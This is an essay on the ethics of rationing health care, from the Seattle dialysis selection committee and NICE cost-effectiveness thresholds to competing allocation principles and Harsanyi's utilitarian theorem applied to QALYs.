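# Values for rationing health care, and the limits of deriving them from first principles

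## What is decided when health care is rationed, and what would it mean to derive the values?

Rationing in health care means withholding a beneficial treatment from some people because there is not enough for all. The shortage may be of objects, such as donor kidneys or intensive-care beds, or of money. Doctors can estimate how long each patient would live with and without the treatment. The rest of the decision depends on values, such as whether a young patient has a stronger claim than an old one, or whether a large benefit to one person should give way to small benefits to many. Careful people disagree about these values, and much of the modern argument starts from a committee that met in Seattle in the early 1960s.

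### The Seattle committee

Until 1960 permanent kidney failure killed everyone who had it. Dialysis machines, which clean the blood outside the body, already existed, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors could use them only for patients whose kidneys would soon recover. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, solved this problem with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. Sanford recounts in *What Scribner Wrought* (2010) that a dialysis centre opened in Seattle in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. Alexander (1962), in the *LIFE* magazine article that made the centre famous, put American deaths from the disease at about 100,000 a year. The treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, for life. Only one in 50 of the dying patients was fit enough for it, but that still left some 2,000 candidates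 a year.

The doctors did not want to choose alone. The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a trade-union leader and a surgeon. Two kidney specialists briefed them but gave them no guidelines, and one of the specialists later said, "We really dumped it on them."

The members first had to reduce the number of candidates. The doctors recommended turning away anyone over 45, because older patients tend to develop other illnesses. They also recommended refusing children, partly because the treatment might terrify a child and partly because taking children would mean refusing parents. The members added a rule that candidates must live in Washington State, whose taxpayers had helped to fund the research. For the remaining candidates, they agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependants,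 income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential. They had also seriously considered drawing straws, and the surgeon told Alexander that he had almost voted for it.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The centre had two places to fill and five candidates: a housewife from Walla Walla, a chemist, an accountant, an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman with three. The housewife's family could not afford to move to Seattle, which counted against her. One member thought that the chemist and the accountant had the most to offer society because they were the best educated. In Sanford's account of the same meeting, the banker wanted to pass them over because they were prosperous and their families would not become a burden if they died. The surgeon saw the businessman's church work as a sign of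 good character, and the lawyer replied that it would also help him to endure a lingering death. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the businessman and the aircraft worker.

Alexander saw that the members were pursuing two aims that often conflict: saving the person who would contribute most, and saving the person whose death would leave the greatest burden. On the committee's record, she wrote, a candidate would do well to father a great many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease. (The last piece of advice would hold under almost any rule. The first two came from this committee's values.)

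The best-known attack was a 1967 law review article by David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, which Sanford describes at length. They called the process an "ethical muddle, and worse". They objected that the members measured worth by middle-class suburban standards, which would count against anyone creative or unconventional. The Pacific Northwest, they wrote, was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They also objected to how the decisions were made. They argued that broad discretion was perhaps defensible while dialysis was experimental, but that after that, justice required an open and more impersonal method. They considered several other criteria and could not say which was best, but they thought any of them would be better than comparing social worth case by case.

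That is a limited conclusion, and later bodies have not got much further. In 2009, advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic. They cited the Seattle episode, rejected a person's overall worth to society as a criterion, and suggested combining several principles instead. Identifying what the Seattle committee did wrong seems much easier than deciding what it should have done.

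### Choosing patients and choosing programmes

The committee stopped selecting patients in 1971. By then, state money, private insurance and donations could pay for every suitable patient. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with kidney failure, which cost far more than expected. More money had ended this shortage, but money spent on dialysis is not available for other care, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of care should get.

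The Seattle committee chose between identified patients. It had five case histories, and three of the five people would die. A health service dividing a budget instead chooses between programmes, and usually nobody can name the people who will lose. Daniels (1998), in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, imagines an insurer with a fixed sum for new treatments. It must compare a treatment for a life-threatening condition with rehabilitation after injury, surgery for a chronic disabling disease, and a drug that relieves modest depression in a large group of people. He notes that in practice an insurer that refuses an expensive drug often does not specify what better use it will make of the money.

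For example, in September 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for, issued draft guidance against lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. Bone reports in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (2026) that NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of HIV more than daily pills do, but still judged it a poor use of NHS money. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, blames the manufacturer's price and points out that generic producers have promised the drug to poor countries for $40 a year. Nobody knows who will catch HIV without the injection, or whose operation or screening test the money would otherwise have paid for, and no charity represents the second group.

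To make such comparisons, health economists need a common unit of benefit, usually the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). QALYs are calculated by multiplying years of life by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. NICE prefers to get the weights from a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Researchers convert the answers into a single number using a "value set", which they build by asking members of the public how good or bad various states of health would be. So measuring benefit already involves some values, and these can change. NICE adopted a new value set in August 2026, as Lamb explains in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026).

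The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health system will normally pay for one additional QALY. Suppose a patient would live four years at a quality of 0.5 on existing treatment, which is 2 QALYs, and five years at 0.8 on a new drug, which is 4. The drug adds 2 QALYs, so if it costs £60,000 more, each extra QALY costs £30,000. That is the middle of NICE's standard threshold range, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), when the range was £20,000 to £30,000, committees treated a drug below it as acceptable on cost, also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation for a drug inside it, and did not regard a drug above it as cost-effective. If the drug in the example cost £80,000 more than existing treatment, each extra QALY would cost £40,000, and a committee would normally refuse it.

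Researchers and NICE disagree about what the threshold should represent. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, hold that it should equal the cost of producing a QALY elsewhere in the health service, because that is what other patients give up. They cite estimates of about £13,000 for the NHS. At that figure, the £60,000 in the example would have bought about 4.6 QALYs for other people, so paying for the drug gains 2 QALYs and loses more than twice as many. They say NICE's original range came from the judgement of the people who set the system up, not from evidence of this kind, and the recent increase followed trade pressure from the United States and warnings from drug companies. NICE (2026), in its annual report, says instead that government decides how much to spend on health and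 that the thresholds are "the manifestation of that choice". Better data could settle what the NHS gives up when it buys a drug, but not whether the NHS should aim only at the largest total of health. The £13,000 figure works as a limit on spending only for someone who thinks it should.

### What a derivation would have to deliver

Values therefore enter through the weights, the threshold and the aim itself. One response is to try to derive them from first principles. This is demanding, because the derivation would have to produce a complete allocation rule from a few general premises and the facts, with no further value judgement.

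The rule would have to be complete, meaning that it ranks any two allocations, though it could rank some as equal. With five candidates and two places, the Seattle committee had ten possible pairs to choose from, and a complete rule would rank all ten. The banker worried that two candidates might one day have the same job, income and number of children. A complete rule could call them equal and let the committee toss a coin, but it could not leave them unranked. The rule would also have to cover budgets, and so compare dialysis for one person with relief from depression for hundreds.

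It would also have to be consistent. If it ranks one allocation above a second and the second above a third, it must rank the first above the third, and it must treat cases alike when they are alike in every way that matters. A committee that rewards contribution to society one moment and the avoidance of burdens the next cannot guarantee consistency.

The hardest condition to meet is that a derivation may use only the general premises and the facts. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, maintain that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation", and the Seattle age limit supports their claim. Older patients do develop more complications, but that fact is a reason to refuse them only if one adds that scarce places should go to the people likely to benefit longest. The doctors' worry about having to turn away parents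 was not a medical consideration. A derivation would have to state every premise of this kind and show that it follows from something more general.

A partial result could still be useful. If all persons have equal moral worth, a candidate's wealth is no reason to save him. That premise alone removes an item from the Seattle list, though it leaves most of the ten pairs unranked.

The general premises on offer belong mostly to three families. The first aims to maximise benefit, counted in lives, years or QALYs. The second gives priority to the worst off: a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off, whether that means sicker now or having had less of life. The third is equal treatment, which for something indivisible such as a kidney means an equal chance of getting it. Imagine one dialysis place and two patients, a woman of 25 who would gain five years from it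 and a man of 60 who would gain fifteen. Someone who wants the most benefit treats the man. Someone who gives strong priority to those who have had least life treats the woman, and a believer in equal chances tosses a coin. (Libertarians stand apart from all this. As Powers and Faden explain in *Inequalities in Health, Inequalities in Health Care* (2000), they deny that there is a moral right to health care in the first place, though many would have the state guarantee the poor a decent minimum.)

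Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough and that an acceptable system must combine several. This makes a derivation harder, because it must also establish how much weight each principle gets. It would have to show how many extra years for the man would outweigh the woman's youth, and justify that number.

### What it can mean not to know the right values

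The Seattle lawyer told Alexander that, in theory, a man's contribution to society should decide the matter. But he admitted he wasn't sure a great painting or a symphony would count for more with him than the needs of a woman with six children. We can understand a doubt like his in several ways.

Perhaps there is a correct answer that nobody has found yet. The lawyer is then like a mathematician with an unsolved problem, and more thought might help. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct. He could know all the facts about both candidates and still be morally uncertain.

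The difficulty may instead be that people disagree. The lawyer might choose the composer while the minister, who tended to favour candidates with younger children, might choose the mother, both without any doubt. Even if one of them is right, a committee that acts for both still has to decide, and a proof that convinces only one of them will not give it a decision that both accept. Powers and Faden write that the libertarian, utilitarian and egalitarian views of health care "were never reconciled".

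There may also be no single answer. Contribution and need may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for trading one off exactly against the other. In that case, even perfect reasoning would not tell the lawyer which should take priority, because there would be no fact about which should. Some choices would still be wrong, such as taking a bribe, but he would simply have to choose among the rest.

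What a decision-maker should do depends on which of these is true. If an answer exists, it makes sense to keep looking for it and meanwhile avoid relying entirely on one theory. If the problem is disagreement, there is more reason to look for a procedure that the losing side can accept. If there is no single answer, a society has to adopt the weights and take responsibility for them. Different cases may also apply to different questions about rationing. A long dispute is weak evidence for any of the three, since we would expect one in every case. Daniels writes that we have no principled solutions to the central problems of rationing, "though we may eventually discover some". He also expects disagreement about the weights to persist, because the weight people give to helping the worst off probably depends on the rest of their moral outlook. Both could be true, since someone might find the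 right weights and fail to persuade anybody.

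## Which criteria compete, and how is each argued for?

Persad and colleagues tested eight principles, two in each of four categories, and concluded that no single one is enough. A lottery and first come, first served are attempts to treat people equally. Sickest first and youngest first favour the worst off. Saving the most lives and saving the most years of life are meant to produce the greatest benefit. The last two give priority to people who will be useful (instrumental value) or who have been useful (reciprocity). Persad and colleagues left out ability to pay because they do not think it a plausible criterion for life-saving treatment.

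They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, though it can still be part of a larger system. They call a principle flawed if it counts something that should not matter, such as wealth, and they think it will spoil any system that contains it.

They sort the eight principles mostly by testing them on cases. A lottery seems right when patients are roughly alike, because it respects their equal standing, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. It seems wrong when one patient would gain 40 years and the other four months, so they conclude that a lottery is insufficient on its own but worth keeping for near-ties. Saving five lives rather than one seems to need no defence when the lives are alike, but they find it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old for 60 years or three 70-year-olds for ten years each. Counting years would favour the 20-year-old, but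 it values a year equally whether the person has already had many years or few. They keep both saving the most lives and saving the most years as principles, but consider neither sufficient on its own.

A case that seems to support a principle can also count against it, as Harris (1985) shows in *The Value of Life*. Most people would rather give 1,000 cancer patients ten more years each than give 120,000 patients one more month each, which suggests that we should count years and not lives. But both options add 120,000 months in total, so if the larger group grows by 1,000 patients, anyone who simply adds up time must prefer to give the single month. In nearly all the arguments below, some cases similarly support a principle and others limit it.

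### Queues and urgency

The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung and intensive-care specialists, defended first come, first served for intensive-care beds as "a natural lottery". The rule spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to a later arrival. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, adds that doctors find it comfortable because nobody appears to have made a decision.

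Persad and colleagues object that the order of arrival is not random. People with money hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or child care. Some well-off American transplant patients put themselves on several waiting lists. For these reasons they judge the principle flawed in practice and exclude it. But a list that counted waiting time from the day a patient's organ failed, rather than the day they registered, would avoid much of this objection. It would still leave out age and prognosis, as a lottery does.

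Treating the sickest first is the usual rule in emergency rooms, and American hospitals also used it to allocate livers and hearts when Persad and colleagues wrote. It fits the common feeling that we must rescue someone who is about to die, and it makes sense when the shortage is temporary, because the others can be helped later. Persad and colleagues call the rule inherently flawed, because how ill someone happens to be today is morally arbitrary. They compare two liver patients, one acutely ill and the other healthier today but with a disease that will eventually destroy her liver. If livers are always short, saving the second patient later means depriving someone else, and she may end up worse off than the first patient is now. Transplants also work less well in the sickest people, and some transplant centres have misrepresented their patients' health to get them organs.

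Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, think this goes too far. A good year later in a career may make up for a lean one earlier, but health does not seem to work that way. They say it would be invidious to leave a patient in severe pain because her life as a whole had gone well. They accept that future patients matter too, but think this only shows that urgency is one consideration among several.

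In their reply, *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) say they were discussing treatments that extend life, not pain relief. They argue that when there is not enough for everyone, the people in greatest need are those who have not had a complete life and could benefit substantially. This answer works only for someone who already agrees that fairness is about whole lives. Without that premise, the liver case shows that sickest first is insufficient by their own definition, not that it is flawed.

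### Usefulness, gratitude and blame

Instrumental value differs from the Seattle committee's social worth in its reason for giving some people priority. In an influenza pandemic, Persad and colleagues would give early vaccination to the people who make the vaccine because this will save other lives, not because vaccine makers matter more. It is hard to decide who qualifies. Funeral directors might be essential in a pandemic but not during a shortage of intensive-care beds, and people will disagree about whether a country needs all its legislators. Student deferments from military service showed how readily people abuse such exemptions. Persad and colleagues allow the principle only in some public health emergencies, and only for people who are genuinely indispensable.

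Reciprocity gives people priority for past contributions or sacrifices. Someone who donated a kidney seems to have a claim if she later needs one, and so might a nurse who was required to treat contagious patients. A laboratory worker who made vaccine in safety and could have been replaced seems to have a much weaker claim. The authors would limit reciprocity to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses, and they worry about demeaning inquiries into how people have lived. Oddly, the system they recommend leaves reciprocity out.

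None of the eight principles is about personal responsibility for illness, which Persad and colleagues mention only in passing. They treat priority for people who agree to improve their health as a kind of instrumental value, and priority for people whose healthy habits have saved resources as a kind of reciprocity. Neither quite captures the usual thought, which is about blame. Suppose two patients need the same liver and would live equally long with it. One has an inherited disease, and the other drank heavily for 30 years knowing the risk. Many people feel that the drinker should give way, because someone who did not choose to be ill should not bear the consequences of his drinking. The general view behind this is luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are unfair when they come from bad luck but not when they come from free choices.

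Harris allows for this idea in his argument for treating patients alike. He says that we suffer the same injustice when we lose our lives "if we do not deserve to die", but he admits in a note that assuming equal injustice may be rash, because people take many risks voluntarily.

The principle is hard to apply consistently. A nurse who catches an infection at work also took a known risk, and so did a climber who falls. If the nurse keeps her place in the queue and the drinker loses his, the rule penalises choices that someone disapproves of, which was the complaint against the Seattle committee. If the drinker started at 14 in a family of drinkers, it is unclear how free his choice was. Doctors often cannot tell how much of an illness came from a patient's habits. Missing out on a liver transplant may also mean death, which seems out of proportion to the fault.

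The principle's appeal may come partly from prognosis. If the drinker is likely to ruin the new liver, that counts against him without any blame, just as it would count against the other patient if her inherited disease were likely to return. Responsibility matters separately only when the prospects are the same, as in the example. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, considers a broader version, that people whose own choices led to bad lives have no complaint as long as they had a reasonable chance of a good one. He doubts that responsibility matters that much in health care, and points out that many people never had that chance. Responsibility could still break ties in clear cases, but a hospital would have to investigate people's lives to find them.

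### Age and the fair innings

Age is much easier to establish, and the arguments about it are better developed. The case for youngest first is that someone who dies at 20 has had less of something supremely valuable, life, than someone who dies at 70. Giving priority by age also differs from giving it by sex or race, because everyone who is now 65 was once 25. The philosopher Norman Daniels argues from prudence that a person who had to spread a fixed amount of care over a whole life would put the life-saving treatment early, to improve the chance of reaching old age. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health*, notes that fairness between generations is a separate requirement, under which each generation should get roughly the same return. A person who is already 65 when such a rule begins gets lower priority without having had the early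 benefit. Persad and Joffe (2021), in *Allocating scarce life-saving resources*, add that people at risk of dying young are more likely to be disadvantaged in other ways, so helping them narrows health disparities.

Harris starts from the opposite view, that each of us who wants to go on living has "the rest of our lives", and nobody knows how long that is. He imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students in their mid-twenties, with time to rescue only twenty of them. He thinks it would be invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!", even if the students ranged from 17 to 55. But most people start to think that age matters when the choice is between a baby and a grandmother of 90.

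The fair innings argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, is a way to keep both reactions. Harris sets the span at 70 years. Everyone younger than that has an equal claim to reach 70, and any years beyond it are a bonus that a person may have to forgo when someone else would otherwise die before 70.

He then raises a difficulty with the case of a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old who need the same dialysis place. Both are under 70, so under the fair innings argument they should toss a coin. But the 30-year-old can say that 40 years already looks like a fairer innings than 30, and a 20-year-old could say the same to the 30-year-old. Repeating this argument lowers the threshold towards zero, until the youngest patient always has priority. One reply compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to finish, a runner given four minutes has no fairer a chance than one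 given three. Harris thinks this reply has some force, but that years of life also have value when the course is unfinished. He ends with a deliberately vague rule, which is to prefer the younger patient only when no reasonable person would doubt that the other is near old age and the younger one is not. Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, reports that Harris later gave up even this rule and argued that age should never count.

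The economist Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, instead treats a fair innings as a quantity of lifetime health that includes quality as well as length, so that health economists can put numbers on it. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) explains that he proposed giving QALYs different weights according to how much lifetime health people can expect. The fair innings argument never favours the older of two patients, whereas maximising QALYs does if the older patient would gain more. Williams found that his version requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

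Davies accepts, for the sake of argument, that fairness is about whole lives, but denies that this justifies putting old people last. He was 34 when he wrote, and if he had died then, his life would not have been worse overall than the lives of some people of 70, who may have had decades of illness, poverty or discrimination. Age is therefore a poor guide to how much good an adult has had, though it is a better guide for children, since anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst off. He also points out that "put the young first" and "put the old last" are different policies, because they treat the people in between differently. A survey that asks people to choose between a child of five and a person of 70 cannot show which policy they support.

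Official bodies also disagree. According to *Systemising triage*, a review of COVID-19 guidelines, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society preferred patients who had lived through fewer stages of life when their clinical priority was similar. The Spanish health ministry rejected this criterion as a violation of equal human dignity.

### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues think that strict youngest-first allocation also gives infants too much priority, because it would save a two-month-old girl before a woman of 20. Their complete lives system combines a modified youngest-first principle with prognosis, saving the most lives, lotteries and, in public health emergencies, instrumental value. They plot a patient's chance of treatment against age as a curve that starts low in infancy, peaks between about 15 and 40, and then declines. They argue that adolescents have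 received years of care and education that an early death would waste, and have formed plans that need a complete life. They intend the system for life-saving resources that are always scarce, such as donor hearts, and say that applying it to health care as a whole would be premature, so it does not cover NICE's decisions about expensive drugs.

Kerstein and Bognar first object to the curve, arguing that if priority goes to those who have had the fewest years, it should go to the infant. The defence that everybody passes through every age does not help here either, because an infant who dies never reaches the favoured ages, whereas an old woman who loses out once benefited from the rule. They also question the argument from investment, since a surgeon of 40 may have had far more training than a student of 20 and little time to use it. Finally, they say that a survey Persad and colleagues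 cite is evidence against the curve. When asked to rank five patients aged 5 to 70, 76% of respondents put the five-year-old first and 13% the 20-year-old.

In their reply, Persad and colleagues base priority on the investment people are entitled to have received by a given age. Everyone is entitled to basic education but nobody to surgical training, so priority stops rising after adolescence. They explain the curve as the sum of two principles, one giving more priority with age and the other less. Their method is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This explains the curve's shape but does not answer the infant's complaint about fairness. Symons (2021), in *Reflective disequilibrium*, finds the same conflict between youngest first and investment, and concludes that the parts of the system do not fit together. The idea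 of investment does not clearly support a peak at 15 to 40 either. Savulescu reviews several versions of it, including Peter Singer's comparison of life to a mountain expedition that is worst to abandon just below the summit, and thinks they favour people in their thirties or forties.

Kerstein and Bognar's other objection is that the system gives no guidance when its principles conflict. They offer three cases:

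- A heart and a set of lungs could together save one 18-year-old, who would live to 70, or separately save two 18-year-olds for two years each.
- A hospital could give a 20-year-old four more years of life, or give two patients of 55 two more years each.
- A single course of influenza medicine could save a 20-year-old for five years or an infant for 80.

Persad and colleagues answer all three. They would save the 18-year-old who can live to 70, and the infant, because in each case only that patient can have a complete life. In the case of the 55-year-olds, they lean towards the 20-year-old but think either choice is permissible and a lottery might be appropriate. These answers are reasonable, but they do not come from the list of principles. The 20-year-old ranks above the infant on the age curve, yet they choose the infant because they give great weight to completing a life, and that weight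 was not in the original system.

Kerstein and Bognar suggest, as a starting point, a rule for choosing between saving more lives and saving more years. It compares how many times more years one option gains with how many times more lives the other saves, and favors the option with the larger ratio. Suppose that we can save one person for 11 years or five people for two years each. The one would gain 1.1 times as many years, but the five are five times as many lives, so the rule favors the five. Persad and colleagues reply with a case in which two people could live 30 years each or 80 people could live one more week. By their arithmetic, the two gain 37.5 times as many years, but the 80 are 40 times as many lives, so the rule favors the 80. They say that any appealing formula will have surprising results somewhere.

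### Three patients and one liver

An invented case shows how much the choice of patient depends on the weight given to each criterion. A hospital has one liver and three patients, none of whom will live long enough to get another. With the liver, a student of 19 would live eight more years, a teacher of 45 would live 20, and a driver of 58 would live 11. Without it, the driver has only days to live, the teacher a month and the student three months. The driver has waited longest, followed by the student and then the teacher.

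| Principle | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | Driver, student, teacher |
| Sickest first | Driver, teacher, student |
| Youngest first | Student, teacher, driver |
| Most years of life | Teacher, driver, student |
| Lottery; most lives; fair innings of 70 | All equal |

Instrumental value and reciprocity do not help to choose among the three, because none of them is needed in an emergency or has made a past sacrifice. Leaving out the two principles that Persad and colleagues reject removes the driver's best arguments, but it does not settle the choice between the student and the teacher. The idea of a complete life does not settle it either, because none of the three would reach 70.

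Suppose the hospital gives each patient one point for every year they are under 70 and one for every year the liver would add to their life. The student gets 59 points (51 plus 8), the teacher 45 and the driver 23, so the student gets the liver. If each added year earns three points instead of one, the student gets 75, the teacher 85 and the driver 45, so the liver goes to the teacher. Someone who thinks urgency matters could add 50 points for a patient with only days to live, which would put the driver first on either scale.

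Persad and colleagues set one limit on the weights, which is that no principle may count "five or even ten times" as much as another. Equal weight and triple weight are both within that limit, so either the student or the teacher could win. Persad and colleagues might say that either choice is permissible, but the hospital would still need some way to pick one.

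## Can a rationing rule be derived from axioms or from an impartial choice?

The hospital with one liver had a list of principles but no way of weighting them. Economists and philosophers have tried to derive the weights from something more basic. Some start from axioms, which are simple conditions on preferences, and prove that anyone whose preferences meet them must rank outcomes by a certain formula. Others ask what rule people would choose if they did not know how it would affect them.

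The axiomatic work bears most directly on the rule "maximise total QALYs". A derivation of that rule must show first that QALYs measure how good a life is for the person living it, and then that society should add them up.

### When QALYs match what a patient prefers

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, worked on the first step. They had in mind heart disease and chronic kidney disease, where a patient may have to choose between a longer life and a better one. They assumed that the patient follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. In this theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and the value of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. They asked when the utility of living T years in a constant state of health equals T multiplied by a quality weight for that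 state, and found three conditions that together guarantee this.

Utility independence means that a patient's attitude to gambles about her quality of life does not depend on how long she will live, and that her attitude to gambles about her length of life does not depend on her health. For example, suppose a woman with moderate pain is offered a drug that is equally likely to cure it or make it severe. She would take the drug if she had one year left, because she could put up with severe pain for that long, but she would refuse it if she had 30 years left. These preferences may be sensible, but they violate utility independence.

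Constant proportional trade-off means that a patient would give up the same fraction of his remaining life for good health however much life he has left. If this holds, a man who would give up six of his last 30 years to be rid of back pain would also give up about ten weeks of his last year. Many people would not, and *The Validity of QALYs* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997) cites studies in which people with little time left refused to trade any of it.

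A patient is risk neutral over life-years if she cares only about the average number of years she can expect. She would be indifferent between 10 years for certain and a coin toss between 20 years and immediate death. A father who wants to see his young children grow up would probably take the 10 years, which violates the condition.

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, later showed that the last condition does nearly all the work. If a patient is risk neutral in every state of health, then a graph of her utility against years is a straight line for each state. No years in pain are the same as no years in good health, so all the lines start from one point, which we can call zero. A straight line from zero means that utility is a fixed number times years, and this is the QALY formula. The other two conditions follow. The authors conclude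 that QALYs represent a person's preferences only if risk neutrality holds, that in general it does not, and that QALYs are therefore an approximation at best. (Counting later years for less than earlier ones, as health economists often do, makes the approximation better.)

Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested the first two conditions on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. The students said how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period with back pain or rheumatism, and what risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure. Only 39 satisfied constant proportional trade-off exactly, 23 satisfied utility independence, and ten satisfied both. Because the questions were unfamiliar, Bleichrodt and Johannesson also let students answer with a range instead of a single number. On the most generous reading, 155 then satisfied constant proportional trade-off, 130 satisfied utility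 independence, and 118 satisfied both. So both conditions may hold roughly for most people, but the evidence is weaker for utility independence.

These failures can matter to a patient. Suppose an operation is equally likely to kill her or give her 20 healthy years, while a drug would give her nine healthy years for certain. The operation offers more QALYs on average, ten against nine, but a cautious patient would prefer the drug. *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents* warns that QALYs can favour the option the patient likes less.

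A health service could reply that it treats thousands of patients, so its average results are almost certain and it has no need to be cautious. That argument is reasonable if the service aims to produce the most health in total. But then it has chosen that aim itself rather than derived it from what patients want.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if every patient were risk neutral, it would not follow that we should add up their QALYs. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. His theorem has three premises:

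- Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of options, from worse to better overall, also follows it.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

From these it follows that we can rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

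W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and n is the number of people. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, calls the Pareto principle "a very weak and hardly objectionable moral postulate", yet a surprising amount follows from it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof using an example with two people and some fruit. The proof also works for two patients, Ann and Bob. Let each patient's utility be 1 if fully cured and 0 if untreated. Let the moral value of curing both be 1 and of curing neither be 0. Curing only Ann then has some value w between 0 and 1, and curing only Bob has some value v.

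Suppose there is also a partial treatment. Ann is indifferent between it and a 60% chance of a cure, so its utility for her is 0.6. For Bob it is 0.5. Giving only Ann this treatment must have a moral value of 0.6w, because she is indifferent between the two options and Bob is unaffected. Likewise, giving it only to Bob has a value of 0.5v.

Comparing two ways of using a coin toss gives the value of treating both Ann and Bob. In the first, both get the treatment on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, Ann gets it on heads and Bob on tails. Each has a 50% chance of treatment either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one way to the other, and by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. The first is worth half the value of treating both. The second is worth half of 0.6w plus half of 0.5v. So treating both must be worth 0.6w + 0.5v, a weighted sum.

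An egalitarian might reject the step of the proof that uses the coins. Ann and Bob share the same fate with the first coin, but one of them always does better than the other with the second. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for risky options.

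Mongin (2017) objects on different grounds, arguing that people can agree on an option for conflicting reasons. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only liver to go to whoever does better on a new test, because each is sure of winning. At least one of them is wrong, and it is hard to see why their agreement should bind anyone else. The theorem also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it holds when the probabilities are known but does not extend to cases where they are uncertain. Early in a pandemic, for example, doctors may have no agreed figure for how likely a ventilator is to save someone.

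### From a weighted sum to total QALYs

Even if we accept the theorem, it is not about QALYs, and its weights could be any positive numbers. Ann's utility could count ten times as much as Bob's because she goes to church. Harsanyi rules this out by adding an axiom of symmetry, which requires the formula to treat everyone alike. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a similar principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Most people would accept something like this, but it is an ethical premise. A member of the Seattle committee who gave a candidate credit for good character was in effect rejecting it.

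Equal weights also make sense only if we can compare how well off different people are. Harsanyi thinks we do this by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and background. This requires us to assume that people's basic reactions are much alike once we allow for such differences. He admits that no observation could test this assumption directly, but says we rely on it too when we believe that other people have feelings.

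QALYs avoid the problem by counting a year in full health as 1 for everybody. That may well be a fair rule for a public service, since few people would want a hospital to prefer cheerful patients. But it is a decision about how to treat people and not a finding about how much they enjoy their lives. (The weights for worse states of health raise a further question, whether they put disabled people at a disadvantage.)

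The best-known objection to Harsanyi, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that the utilities in the theorem come from people's attitudes to gambles and may not rise in proportion to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, total well-being is the same but total utility is only about 3.2. Someone who accepts the theorem would then have to give priority to the worst off rather than simply maximise well-being.

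Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" probably had no precise scale before expected utility theory, so Harsanyi was free to define one using gambles. On her view the dispute is mostly about words. This defence may work for Harsanyi's utilitarianism, but it does not work for QALYs, which already have a scale made up of years and quality weights. Whether utility is proportional to QALYs is therefore a real question, and the answer again depends on risk neutrality.

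The last gap is that QALYs count only health, whereas utility in Harsanyi's theorem covers everything that matters to a person, including work, money and family. A treatment that gets a pianist back on stage might add as many QALYs as one that lets an accountant garden without pain, but add far more utility. A health service has good reasons to ignore this difference, such as not wanting officials to judge people's careers, but those reasons are also ethical and do not follow from the theorem.

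### The fair coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) attacked the premise that the moral ranking follows expected utility theory. Suppose there is one kidney, Ann and Bob would each gain ten years from it, and it is equally good for either of them to have it. A coin toss leads to one of these equally good results, so expected utility theory counts the toss as just as good as giving the kidney to Ann. But most people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob what Diamond calls a "fair shake".

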